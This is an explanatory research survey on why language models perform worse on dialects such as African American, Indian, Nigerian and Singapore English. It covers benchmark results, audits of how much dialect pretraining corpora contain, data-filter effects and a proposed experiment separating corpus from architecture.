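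Lin and colleagues also used rules to insert AAE grammar into the standard prompts. Scores fell further as they added more features, but even the version with the most features lowered scores less than the speakers' own rewrites did. In the question-answering test with RoBERTa, rule-generated Indian English overstated the gap, so synthetic dialect can evidently either understate or overstate it.

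### The 2026 rerun

In August 2026, Yang repeated the test on newer models with a rebuilt benchmark of 1,200 problems. Yang corrected mistakes in the prompts, removed duplicates and made the planning questions harder by requiring answers in seconds. The table gives accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, except in the last column.

| Model | Standard (%) | AAE (%) | Gap in points | Increase in wrong answers | Gap without chain-of-thought |
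|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 35% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 34% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3, larger version | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 57% | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 8% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 17% | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 13% | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 5% | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 12% | 3.3 |

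Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-5.5's score on standard English from 63.3% to 91.1%, but it barely changed the average dialect gap across the eight models (3.5 points with it, 3.3 without). The larger model had the smaller gap in all four families except Qwen. With 1,200 items, a 1.5-point gap for a single model could be chance, but all sixteen comparisons are much less likely to show a gap in the same direction by chance, even though they share the same questions.

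These figures can't show whether the gap has shrunk since 2024, because Yang changed the test. Llama 3 8B lost 1.6 points with chain-of-thought prompting in the 2024 study, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.7 in Yang's rerun. The edits to the benchmark and prompts probably affect the size of the gap as much as the model's generation does.

### Thirty-eight varieties

ReDial covers only AAE. *Trans-EnV* covers 18 regional dialects and 20 kinds of learner English (ten native languages at two levels of skill). It tests seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini. On average, scores fell by 1.3 points on knowledge questions and 4.7 on reasoning questions for the dialects, and by 10.9 and 22.6 for learner English.

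The drops reported for learner English are probably overstated. The largest, 46.3 points, is Gemini 2.5 Pro's on WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses which of two words fits a sentence. The seven models averaged between 37% and 47% on the learner versions. A model that didn't understand the sentences would score about 50% by guessing, so the rewriting probably damaged many of the items. People checked 200 rewrites that the software had accepted as faithful and found that about one in six had changed the meaning. One mathematics problem became "Joe has twice many car Robert", which people would also struggle to understand.

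WinoGrande also accounts for most of the dialect drop in reasoning. Averaged over the seven models, dialects lower scores by about 11 points on WinoGrande but only 2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

*Trans-EnV* concludes that reasoning models are more robust, but its own figures barely support this. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, scored an average of 2.7 points lower on the dialect versions of the six benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B scored about 3 points lower. The other reasoning model it singles out, o4-mini, scored 6.6 points higher on the dialect versions of one benchmark than on the original, which suggests a fault in the original run. On an instruction-following test, o4-mini fell from 91.5% to 74.9% when the instructions were in AAE, while Llama 3.3 fell from 88.4% to 83.7%.

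Reported drops can also overstate the dialect gap, depending on which questions they count. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to rewrite three sets of multiple-choice questions and reported drops of up to 20%. That figure covers only questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, so it leaves out wrong answers that became right. For example, Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on a set of knowledge questions in both standard and Singapore English, but its score fell by 21.6 points on the questions it had first answered correctly. When all the rewritten questions are counted, AAE lowered scores by at most 3.6 points.

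Pan and colleagues also applied grammar rules one at a time. Three rules each accounted for at least 45% of the performance loss from the full dialect on the questions where they applied: using "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's a problem with the car"), dropping the copula before a noun, and using "y'all".

### Requests to an email assistant

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.5, on three email benchmarks. In EnronQA, the model finds facts in an archive of messages, and in ToolTalk and WorkBench, it carries out tasks with software tools. The researchers made the dialect requests with Multi-VALUE and applied every rule wherever it fit, so the text is a worst case. A language model rewrote the same requests in other styles. Changes are in points, and an asterisk marks those statistically significant at the 5%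 level.

| Wording of the request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score (%) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Formal English | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Indirect request | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |

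On EnronQA, most of the dialect loss came from the model doing worse at answering from the right email after the software had found it. On the two tool-using benchmarks, rewording into formal English hurt performance at least as much as rewording into most dialects. Formal English is common in training text, so a drop after rewording doesn't by itself show that the model has seen too little of that kind of English. ToolTalk also has only 50 conversations, so the Nigerian English result amounts to three or four of them.

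### Standard continuations after AAE

A chatbot that solves a problem in AAE may still steer its user toward standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) tested for this in six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took 17,479 AAE tweets, had Gemini 3 Flash translate them into standard English, and split each text into an opening $x$ and a continuation $y$. They then compared how probable each model found the two continuations:

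$$b_{\text{std}} = \log P(y_{\text{std}} \mid x_{\text{std}}) - \log P(y_{\text{AAE}} \mid x_{\text{std}})$$

$$b_{\text{AAE}} = \log P(y_{\text{AAE}} \mid x_{\text{AAE}}) - \log P(y_{\text{std}} \mid x_{\text{AAE}})$$

Each $b$ is positive when the model gives a higher probability to the continuation in the same dialect as the opening. The bias score is the average of $b_{\text{std}} - b_{\text{AAE}}$. Suppose the log-probability of the standard continuation exceeds that of the AAE continuation by 5 after a standard opening and by 3 after an AAE opening. Then $b_{\text{std}}$ is 5, $b_{\text{AAE}}$ is −3 and the score is 8. A model that favours the opening's dialect equally strongly after standard and AAE openings scores 0.

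All six models assigned a higher probability to the standard continuation, even after an AAE opening. The bias score was highest for tweets with syntactic features, above all negative concord ("ain't nobody"). Negative concord was also among the rules that most often caused RoBERTa to answer incorrectly on MNLI. However, the bias scores compare different tweets rather than the same tweet with and without a feature, so other differences between the tweets may contribute. The probability comparison also favours the standard text from the start, because that text is the fluent output of another language model, while the AAE text is a tweet with slang and irregular spelling.

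In a second test, each model was given both continuations and had to choose the better one. After AAE openings, Phi-4 chose the standard one 59.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 chose each about equally often, and Gemma 3 chose the AAE one 63.4% of the time. But on a smaller test set from the same tweets, Gemma 3 chose AAE only 42.9% of the time, so the result depends heavily on the sample.

The researchers also shifted the models' choices without further training. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations on AAE and on standard openings, and added it to four layers while the model ran. This raised the share of AAE choices after AAE openings by 18 to 24 percentage points. At least part of the bias seems to be a default toward standard English, since the models already contain enough information about AAE to choose differently.

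*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar split between recognising AAE and writing it. The researchers gave the model 100 excerpts from recorded interviews and asked whether each of five AAE features was present. It scored an F1 of 0.91 with reasoning on and 0.69 with it off. But when the model had to continue the conversation, 5.0% of its replies contained one of the features with reasoning on, compared with 7.1% with it off. In the real interviews, 14 of the 100 next turns contained one. Painter and colleagues also measure dialect understanding and production separately. Naming a variety is harder than spotting a feature defined in the prompt, and Oh and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.1 struggled both to identify English dialects and to write them.

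A model could solve every AAE problem in ReDial and still rate the writer as less employable. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models AAE tweets and standard versions of them, then compared the models' judgements of the writer's employability, criminality and personality. Prejudice against AAE persisted in instruction-trained models even where their overt racial bias had fallen. These judgements have no answer key, so they can't be scored for accuracy as ReDial's problems are.

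### Why the cause remains open

Several of these researchers suspect that the training corpus is a cause of the gap. Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, found that six models, including GPT-4, had more trouble interpreting and producing AAE than standard English, and pointed to how little AAE common training sets contain. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* suggests the same cause for Gemini's replies, along with preference training and reasoning examples written in standard English. Neither paper tested the idea by training a model on a different corpus. Yang examined the models more closely, with experiments on character-level input and training gradients, but did not train a model either.

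None of these studies compares models that differ only in their training text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, for example, also differ in tokenizer, size and instruction training. The Phi-3 models offer the closest comparison, because Microsoft pretrained them on "textbook" data that probably contains little dialect. With direct questions, their gaps on ReDial were 4.6, 10.9 and 5.9 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The Llama models lost between 0.9 and 6.6 points, and the two Mistral models lost 8.3 and 11.4. Textbook-style pretraining did not consistently produce the largest gaps, and the gaps of the three Phi-3 models differed by more than a factor of two despite their shared approach to data.

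*Trans-EnV* makes a more specific argument that scarce training text is a cause. Models did worse on the English of Arabic and Turkish learners than on that of French and Italian learners, and Arabic and Turkish have smaller shares of two large multilingual corpora. But those shares measure text in the two languages, not English written by their speakers. Arabic and Turkish are also further from English, so the rewriting may have lost more of the meaning. *Trans-EnV* also found that dialects further from standard English tend to have larger drops in performance, but this pattern would appear whether the cause was scarce training text, awkward tokens or meaning lost in rewriting.

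Training data could also cause a gap on ReDial even if it contained enough dialect. The problems come from public benchmarks, some of them online since 2021, so a model may have been trained on the standard versions, and perhaps the answers. Lin and colleagues replaced the function names in the programming tasks, which makes memorised solutions less useful, but they kept the rest of the wording. Prior exposure could also explain the result of the control with misspelled text, because a model may still recognise a familiar problem with typos but not one completely rewritten in AAE.

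## Checking how much dialect a pretraining corpus contains

The claim that scarce training text causes the dialect gap rests on a number: the share of a corpus that is in the dialect. For GPT-4o or Llama 3 nobody outside the developers can count it, but several large corpora are open to download. An audit of one goes in this order:

1. Choose a dialect classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be in each of several varieties.
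2. Run it on every document, or on a random sample if the corpus is too large.
3. Have native speakers read some of the documents it picks out, and correct the count for its mistakes.
4. Find out where the confirmed texts come from and which grammatical features they contain.
5. Run the filters that built the corpus on dialect and standard text, and compare what they keep.

Deas and colleagues did all of this for AAE in 12 corpora. There seems to be no comparable audit of Indian, Nigerian or Singapore English.

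### A classifier trained on tweets

Deas and colleagues used the classifier from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built without any tweets labelled by dialect. Blodgett and colleagues started with 59.2 million public tweets from 2013 that included the sender's location. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the proportions of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents across each user's tweets.

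The model keeps one list of word frequencies for each of the four groups and assumes that every word in a tweet was drawn from one of them. Software begins with a guess for each word and then redraws the guesses many times. The probability of assigning word $w$ in message $m$ by user $u$ to group $k$ is

$$p(k) \propto \frac{N_{wk} + \beta/V}{N_k + \beta} \cdot \frac{N_{mk} + \alpha\,\pi_{uk}}{N_m + \alpha}$$

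$N_{wk}$ is the number of times $w$ is currently assigned to group $k$ across all tweets, and $N_k$ is the number of words assigned to that group. $N_{mk}$ is the number of words in the message assigned to the group, $N_m$ is the number of words in the message, $\pi_{uk}$ is the group's share of the user's neighbourhoods, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\beta$ is a smoothing constant. The first fraction is large when the word is typical of the group. The second is large when many other words in the message are assigned to the group or the group makes up a large share of the user's neighbourhoods. Blodgett and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, which gives the neighbourhood as much weight as ten words, about the length of an average tweet. A text's probability of being AAE is the share of its words assigned to the Black-aligned list. When a text's location is unknown, the classifier starts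 from equal proportions.

This works fairly well on Twitter. Of 31 spellings that linguists had tied to AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as frequent in the Black-aligned list as elsewhere, and "sholl" for "sure" was about 1,800 times as frequent. Habitual "be" appeared 12 times as often in tweets by strongly Black-aligned users as in tweets by white-aligned users.

But the classifier scores each word separately and ignores word order. "He nice" consists of two words that every variety uses, so the score doesn't reflect the missing "is". The classifier finds AAE mostly through spelling and vocabulary, which is enough on Twitter because people who drop the copula there often also write "talmbout" for "talking about". It can misclassify AAE in conventional spelling, as in a printed interview, as standard English. A long article that quotes a few sentences of AAE will also score as standard,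 because the score is an average over all its words.

The classifier also often mistakes other text on web pages for AAE, because odd strings there have many causes. The examples Deas and colleagues print include a list of rappers' names (probability 0.80), a document that is mostly rows of "#" characters (0.80), and the source code of a Zoom client (0.61). Their annotators also came across Hawaiʻi Creole, and one of the printed song lyrics, with the line "Catch am, catch am!", appears to be Nigerian Pidgin.

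When the dialect is rare, false positives can outnumber correct matches even if the classifier's error rate is low. Suppose 100 documents in a million are in African American English (AAE), and a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags one in a thousand of the others. It then returns about 1,090 documents, of which about 8% are AAE.

### Twelve corpora

Deas and colleagues counted a document as AAE if AAE was the most likely of the classifier's four categories. The table lists eight of their corpora, with C4 in two versions. Most consist largely of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive.

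| Corpus | What it is | Documents | Classed as AAE | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Pages linked on Reddit | 8 million | 858 | 0.01% |
| The Pile | Mixed collection, little of it from Common Crawl | 140 million | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 | Filtered Common Crawl snapshot, used for T5 | 365 million | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| C4 without its block list | The same, with "bad word" pages left in | 395 million | 447,032 | 0.11% |
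| RefinedWeb | Filtered Common Crawl, used for Falcon | 968 million | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| RedPajama | Mixed collection, mostly Common Crawl | 968 million | 63,189 | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages chosen for educational content | 1.8 billion | 15,907 | 0.0009% |
| Dolma | Mixed collection, used for the first OLMo | 2.5 billion | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | Lightly filtered Common Crawl | 20.8 billion (sampled) | | 0.18% |

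OpenWebText is the only one of RoBERTa's sources in the audit. Deas and colleagues reported 2,684 dialect documents in it, or 0.03%, in a March 2025 preprint, but the published count is a third of that. The RedPajama-v2 figure is also rough, with a margin of 0.09 percentage points either way. The counts printed beside it (684,099 of 176 million sampled documents) work out to 0.39%.

OpenWebText contains so little AAE because it is built from links that Reddit users upvoted, and those links lead mostly to mainstream news. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found that 1% of OpenWebText's web domains supply 75% of its documents, with the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post at the top of the list.

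### Correcting for false positives

The shares in the table include the rappers' names and the source code. To see how much of the count was AAE, Deas and colleagues gave 1,054 of the C4 texts to three annotators, all of them AAE speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics. For each band of classifier probability, they reported the share of texts in which the annotators saw features of AAE. Multiplying each of these shares by the number of C4 documents in its band gives a corrected count, which the paper doesn't publish.

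| Classifier's probability of AAE | C4 documents | Confirmed by annotators | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,743 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,687 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,585 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 285 |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% | 28 |
| All | 60,204 | 42.1% | 25,328 |

About 25,000 documents in 365 million is 0.007%, or one in 14,000.

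This estimate covers only documents to which the classifier gave an AAE probability of 0.5 or above. With four categories, AAE can be the most likely one at a lower probability, as it is for the other 220,000 of the 280,604 documents counted in C4. If annotators confirmed these at the same rate as documents in the 0.5 to 0.6 band, the total would be about 124,000 documents, or 0.03%, which is still less than half the uncorrected share. Neither estimate includes AAE that the classifier missed.

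The correction also depends heavily on a small number of annotated texts. The lowest band holds 70% of the documents but supplied only a tenth of the annotated texts, so its 44.7% comes from roughly 100 texts and could easily be off by 10 points. Deas and colleagues chose more texts with high probabilities because earlier studies commonly used 0.8 as the threshold for AAE. An auditor who mainly wants a total should have annotators spend most of their time on the lowest bands.

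A threshold of 0.8 doesn't give a cleaner sample either, because the confirmed share falls as the probability rises. There was some sign of this on Twitter, where habitual "be" and two other AAE constructions were most frequent in tweets with probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8 and less frequent above that. The highest-scoring tweets were shorter, so a single word could determine the score. A web page made up entirely of AAE-like strings is more likely to be a list than a conversation.

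### Lyrics, advertisements and missing grammar

Some of the confirmed documents are unlike the AAE that a person would type to a chatbot. In C4, 12% of the documents classed as AAE share a run of eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics, and without the block list nearly 15% do. Deas and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because no collection of lyrics is complete and spellings vary. The figures could also be too high, because eight tokens can be an ordinary phrase that happens to occur in a song. In the other corpora, between about 2% and 50% of the documents share a longer run of 13 tokens with the lyrics.

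Annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They judged 70% of these to be machine-generated. Others came from company accounts imitating AAE in advertisements ("Ball out by clicking the link below") or from forum posts that exaggerate the dialect. Excluding 51% of the corrected count would leave about 12,000 documents by native speakers in all of C4.

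These judgements are uncertain. The annotators' agreement on the four-point scale was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement), though it rose to 0.62 when the scale was reduced to yes or no. In an earlier study by the same group, annotators judged 21% of human-written AAE texts to be unnatural or not human. The 51% therefore probably includes some native speakers.

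Web addresses give little information about the sources of the AAE documents. Only about 5% of the documents came from sites in a directory of popular websites, and most of those were entertainment sites. Because 17% of the AAE documents occur in more than one corpus, combining corpora yields less distinct dialect text than the sum of their separate counts.

Deas and colleagues ran a second classifier, trained to recognise 17 grammatical constructions of AAE. Dropped copulas and multiple negatives were among the most frequent in C4, as they are in speech. Negative inversion ("Won't nothing be enough") was extremely rare, although it is common among both urban and rural AAE speakers. A model trained on C4 may have many examples of one AAE construction and hardly any of another, and measuring only the dialect's total share of the corpus would miss this difference.

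### What the filters remove

Common Crawl contains advertisements, computer code and pages in many languages, and developers discard most of it. Each filter they use can also remove text written in dialect.

Language detection usually comes first. Blodgett and colleagues found that langid.py, a popular detector, marked 13.2% of tweets by strongly Black-aligned users as not English, compared with 7.6% for white-aligned users. They read 300 tweets that both langid.py and Twitter's own detector had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. Adding their demographic model as a second check raised the share of AAE tweets recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5% on tweets from the following year. A web page gives a detector far more text than a tweet does, so the loss in a web corpus is probably smaller.

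C4 also drops every page that contains a word from a list of "bad" words, originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured the effect with the Blodgett classifier. The list removed 42% of the documents classed as AAE and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of the white-aligned ones. Much of what it removed was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 excluded documents, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual, and others were about medicine or law. Some listed words are offensive from one speaker and friendly from another, such as a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed.

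The counts in the table above are roughly consistent with this, since C4 lost 37% of its AAE documents to the list. Both audits put AAE's share of C4 at 0.07%, but they used the same classifier, so neither confirms the other. The list made every grammatical feature rarer and reduced dropped copulas more than most. The list partly served its purpose, since annotators found fewer of the remaining AAE texts inappropriate for a model to produce, though they seldom agreed on which ones.

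Other filters score a page by how closely it resembles text that the developers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit from ordinary Common Crawl. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier, using OpenWebText for the Reddit pages, and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was small. Articles scored one point higher out of 100 where there were 17 more college graduates per 100 adults, or where house prices were twice as high. Together, all the school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools.

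The subject of an article mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the election scored 35 points above those about food. The filter also gave reliable and unreliable news sites the same scores, so it wasn't measuring accuracy. The study didn't measure dialect, and its findings on wealth and place are only indirectly relevant to AAE. The words "I" and "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points, which is more relevant because AAE is mostly a spoken, conversational variety.

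Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters, including detectors of English and of toxic language, on documents from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower scores to documents classed as AAE than to the same number classed as white-aligned, so these filters favour standard text. But the AAE documents were chosen for having an estimated probability of at least 0.8 of being AAE, and when annotators checked such documents in C4, they confirmed only about 30% as AAE. Many of the texts that the filters marked down may therefore have been keyword lists, which a filter ought to remove.

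The AAE documents were also shorter, with an average length of 510 compared with 785 for the others. On the GPT-3 filter, doubling an article's length added 9 points, so length could account for part of the difference. By contrast, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a 2025 study of quality filters, describes a classifier that scored short texts higher because the examples of good text in its training set happened to be short.

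A second experiment used transcribed interviews, tweets and song lyrics as AAE-like text. The tweets came from users whom Blodgett and colleagues' model had marked as strongly Black-aligned, and the lyrics from a random sample of hip hop and rap songs, so some of the tweets and lyrics may not be AAE. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews above both the tweets and the lyrics, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The filters seem to penalize everyday spoken AAE less than tweets and lyrics, but the experiment had no standard English interviews, tweets or lyrics for comparison. A cleaner test would give a filter parallel texts, such as an AAE tweet and its standard English rewrite, and count how often it keeps only one.

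If filtering is part of the reason corpora contain so little AAE, developers could loosen the filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares standard, relaxed and unfiltered versions of Common Crawl and concludes that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to poor text, which suggests that looser filters would do models little harm. But they wouldn't bring in much AAE. Without the block list, AAE's share of C4 rises from 0.07% to 0.11%, and it is still a fraction of one percent in RedPajama-v2, which had little filtering. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources probably matters more than filtering, since transcripts of everyday speech are rarely online.

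### Indian, Nigerian and Singapore English

The Blodgett method needs detailed official records of where a dialect's speakers live, and it works because AAE is closely tied to one census category. For English in India, Nigeria or Singapore, most evidence is about where a web page comes from, which is a poor guide to how it is written. A newspaper and a teenager's blog from Mumbai would both be classed as Indian, though they may be written in very different English.

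Dodge and colleagues looked up the location of the servers behind 175,000 pages in C4. About half were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, Pakistan 0.06%, and Nigeria 0.03%, or fewer than 30 pages in the sample. The figures for these three countries are too low because many sites rent servers abroad.

Website owners often say where they are on their "about" pages. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extracted places from the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, and India came third after the United States and Britain. The study then applied ten common filters. The rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, which check length, repetition and symbols, removed 30% of pages from Southern Asia and 29% from South-eastern Asia, against 26% from Northern America. Topic made a larger difference, with removal rates ranging from 19% for legal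 pages to 47% for pages on women's fashion. All the sites had already passed one English detector, so the study couldn't count those the detector had rejected.

The largest recent attempt is *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), which labelled 30.9 billion web documents by region. It used only the web address and the language and place declared in archived copies of the same site. This gave no region for 74% of documents. The labels it did give were often debatable. Among 1,000 addresses with the most confident labels, 41% matched the region declared on the page itself and 22% matched the location of the server. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore advise against treating a label as the location of a document's author. An auditor could still use the labels to narrow a search, for example by looking for dialect only in English pages marked India, Nigeria or Singapore.

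Measuring how much dialect a corpus contains requires a dialect detector, and there is little material for building one. The simplest detector is a word list. *Wiktionary as a Crowdsourced Lexicon for English Dialects* (2026) finds that Wiktionary has entries for Indian, Pakistani, Kenyan, South African, Malaysian and Philippine English, while the Oxford English Dictionary lacks the Kenyan and Pakistani varieties. Its comparison does not include Nigerian or Singapore English. Word lists also don't capture differences in grammar.

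A classifier must be trained on reliable examples, such as those in the International Corpus of English, which linguists compiled by country. After cleaning, Painter and colleagues had 1.57 million tokens for India, 1.41 million for Singapore and 1.31 million for Nigeria. C4, by comparison, has 156 billion tokens. Because a feature such as the emphatic "only" is rare even in Indian speech, a detector would have to make almost no mistakes to give a meaningful count on web pages.

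Spelling is much easier to count. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared the frequencies of 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six corpora, including two of RoBERTa's sources, BookCorpus and Wikipedia. American spellings made up 87% of the matches in BookCorpus, 73% in Wikipedia and 75% in C4, though the Wikipedia copy was from 2024, newer than the one RoBERTa was trained on. Schools and newspapers in India and Nigeria largely follow British conventions, so the counts can't distinguish Indian and Nigerian writers from British ones.

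### What a low share means

A low share gives the dialect little weight in the training loss and in the tokenizer's vocabulary, but the model may still see many examples of it. C4's documents average about 430 tokens, so 25,000 of them would hold around 11 million tokens of AAE, seven times as many as in the cleaned Indian collection. The Pile and Dolma have similar shares, 0.08% and 0.12%, but Dolma has 28 times as many documents classed as AAE. If learning a construction depends on how often the model has seen it, the number of documents matters more than the share, and models trained on the larger recent corpora may learn more AAE even though the share has hardly changed.

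Counting dialect documents also misses dialect within Standard English documents, such as dialogue in a novel. White Southerners also use many features that are common in AAE, so a model can learn those features from text that no AAE classifier would pick out.

It is also not obvious what share would be fair. Deas and colleagues compare their figures with the roughly 10% of Americans who speak AAE. That is a high benchmark for a corpus of web pages, because AAE speakers also write standard English, and companies or people outside the United States write much of the web. Casual American writing gives a lower benchmark. In the tweets Blodgett and colleagues studied, the users with the strongest AAE alignment wrote 830,000 of 59.2 million messages, or 1.4%, which is about 18 times the uncorrected share in C4.

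Comparing models trained on the audited corpora wouldn't show whether the scarcity of AAE causes the dialect gap. AAE's share ranges from 0.0009% to 0.18%, so no corpus has much of it, and the corpora with more AAE also differ from the others in size, sources and filters.

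## Designing an experiment that separates the corpus from the architecture

Comparing the dialect gaps of BERT and RoBERTa would reveal little about what causes a gap. The two models share an architecture, so the comparison can't measure the effect of architecture. It can't isolate the effect of the corpus either, because Liu and colleagues changed several other things when they enlarged BERT's training text.

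| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 16 GB | 160 GB |
| Passages processed | 256 million (1 million steps of 256) | About 4 billion (500,000 steps of about 8,000) |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| Blanks | Chosen once, before training | Chosen afresh on every pass |
| Extra task | Judging whether one passage follows another | None |

The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa scored 86.6% and 90.2% on MNLI, a difference of 3.6 points. RoBERTa had already reached 89.0% when trained only on books and Wikipedia, as BERT was, so 2.4 of those points came from the new training method, which included processing three times as many passages. Someone comparing only the finished models might credit the whole difference to the added news and web pages.

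Newer encoders present the same problem. ModernBERT's developers reported better scores than DeBERTaV3's without disclosing their training text, so the improvement could have come from the design or the data. To separate the two, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, trained ModernBERT on a French corpus of 275 billion tokens that had already been used to train a RoBERTa-type model and a DeBERTaV3-type model. On the French version of a test similar to MNLI, the RoBERTa type scored 81.8%, ModernBERT 83.3% and the DeBERTaV3 type 84.8%. A second ModernBERT, trained on a larger and more strictly filtered corpus, scored 83.7%.

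The choice of design therefore affected scores more than the choice of corpus did (3 points compared with 0.4). But only ModernBERT was trained on both corpora, so it's unclear whether the other designs would have gained more from the filtered text. Each ModernBERT score also comes from a single pretraining run, and none of the tests measured dialect.

### Three corpora and two architectures

A study of the dialect gap can avoid these problems by training every architecture on every corpus. The smallest useful version has three corpora and two architectures, which makes six combinations, or cells.

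The experiment uses three corpora with the same number of tokens, counted with one tokenizer. The first is edited standard English, such as news, books and encyclopedia articles. The second is informal standard English, such as forum posts, reviews and interview transcripts. The third, the dialect-rich corpus, has the same mixture of informal sources, but a large share of it, perhaps half, comes from dialect speakers, and native speakers have checked a sample.

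The experiment could compare RoBERTa's architecture, which takes subwords (whole words or pieces of them) as input, with a model that takes individual characters. A character model avoids awkward splits, such as "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. But the two models differ in their unit of input as well as their network, so a careful study would add a third architecture that uses RoBERTa's tokenizer. Antoun and colleagues gave ModernBERT the same tokenizer as the DeBERTaV3-type model for this reason.

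Each combination of corpus and architecture needs several training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tune every model on the same labelled standard English examples and measure its gap on the same parallel pairs. The CAMeLBERT models for Arabic and the BERnaT models for Basque partly follow this design, because they vary the corpus for one type of architecture.

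### What each control rules out

The experiment includes a corpus of informal Standard English to separate the effect of register from that of dialect. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter next-word models, each on English web text from a single register, for up to 100 billion tokens. On standard benchmarks, models trained on instructions or descriptions did best, while those trained on lyrics or news were among the worst. Adding forum discussions and speech to a good mixture of registers lowered the model's average score.

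A dialect corpus full of lyrics and forum posts could lower a model's standard English score because of its register alone, which would shrink the dialect gap without any improvement on dialect. In the three-corpus design, the change in scores from edited to informal text measures the effect of register, and the change from informal to dialect-rich text measures the effect of dialect. This separation depends on how accurately the texts are sorted, and informal writing that a classifier labels standard will still contain some dialect.

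Topic is harder to match. In *Variation and Instability in Dialect-Based Embedding Spaces*, Dunn (2023) built billion-word corpora of English from North America, Europe, Africa and South Asia, each half tweets and half web pages to keep register constant. Dunn then trained embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it, and compared each word's 50 nearest neighbours across corpora. The neighbours of "posh" overlapped by 66% when Dunn retrained on reshuffled North American text, but by 0% between the North American and European corpora.

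The overlap for "justice" was 82% between North American retrainings but 32% between North American and European ones. Dunn explains that the word has the same sense in both regions but different local references, so part of the difference comes from what people in each region write about. A researcher can reduce this effect by sorting documents by subject and sampling the same proportions of sport, music and politics for each corpus.

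Matching size means matching both the amount of distinct text and the total number of tokens each model processes in training. Dialect text is scarce, so researchers may repeat it until the token totals match. Myntti and colleagues repeated their speech data three times and their lyrics about five times to reach 100 billion tokens. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of Québec French that varies the ratio of formal to informal text, doesn't repeat any source to fill its quota. Some repetition is harmless for a masked model, since different tokens can be masked on each pass, but every cell of the experiment should have the same amount of repetition.

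Removing text also makes the corpus smaller. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) retrained a model on the Pile after filtering out toxic documents. The strictest filter removed 9% of the corpus and lowered the model's average score on four tests of recognising toxic text from 88.6 to 87.7. Part of a drop that small could come from having less text, so a better comparison would include a model trained on the Pile with a random 9% removed.

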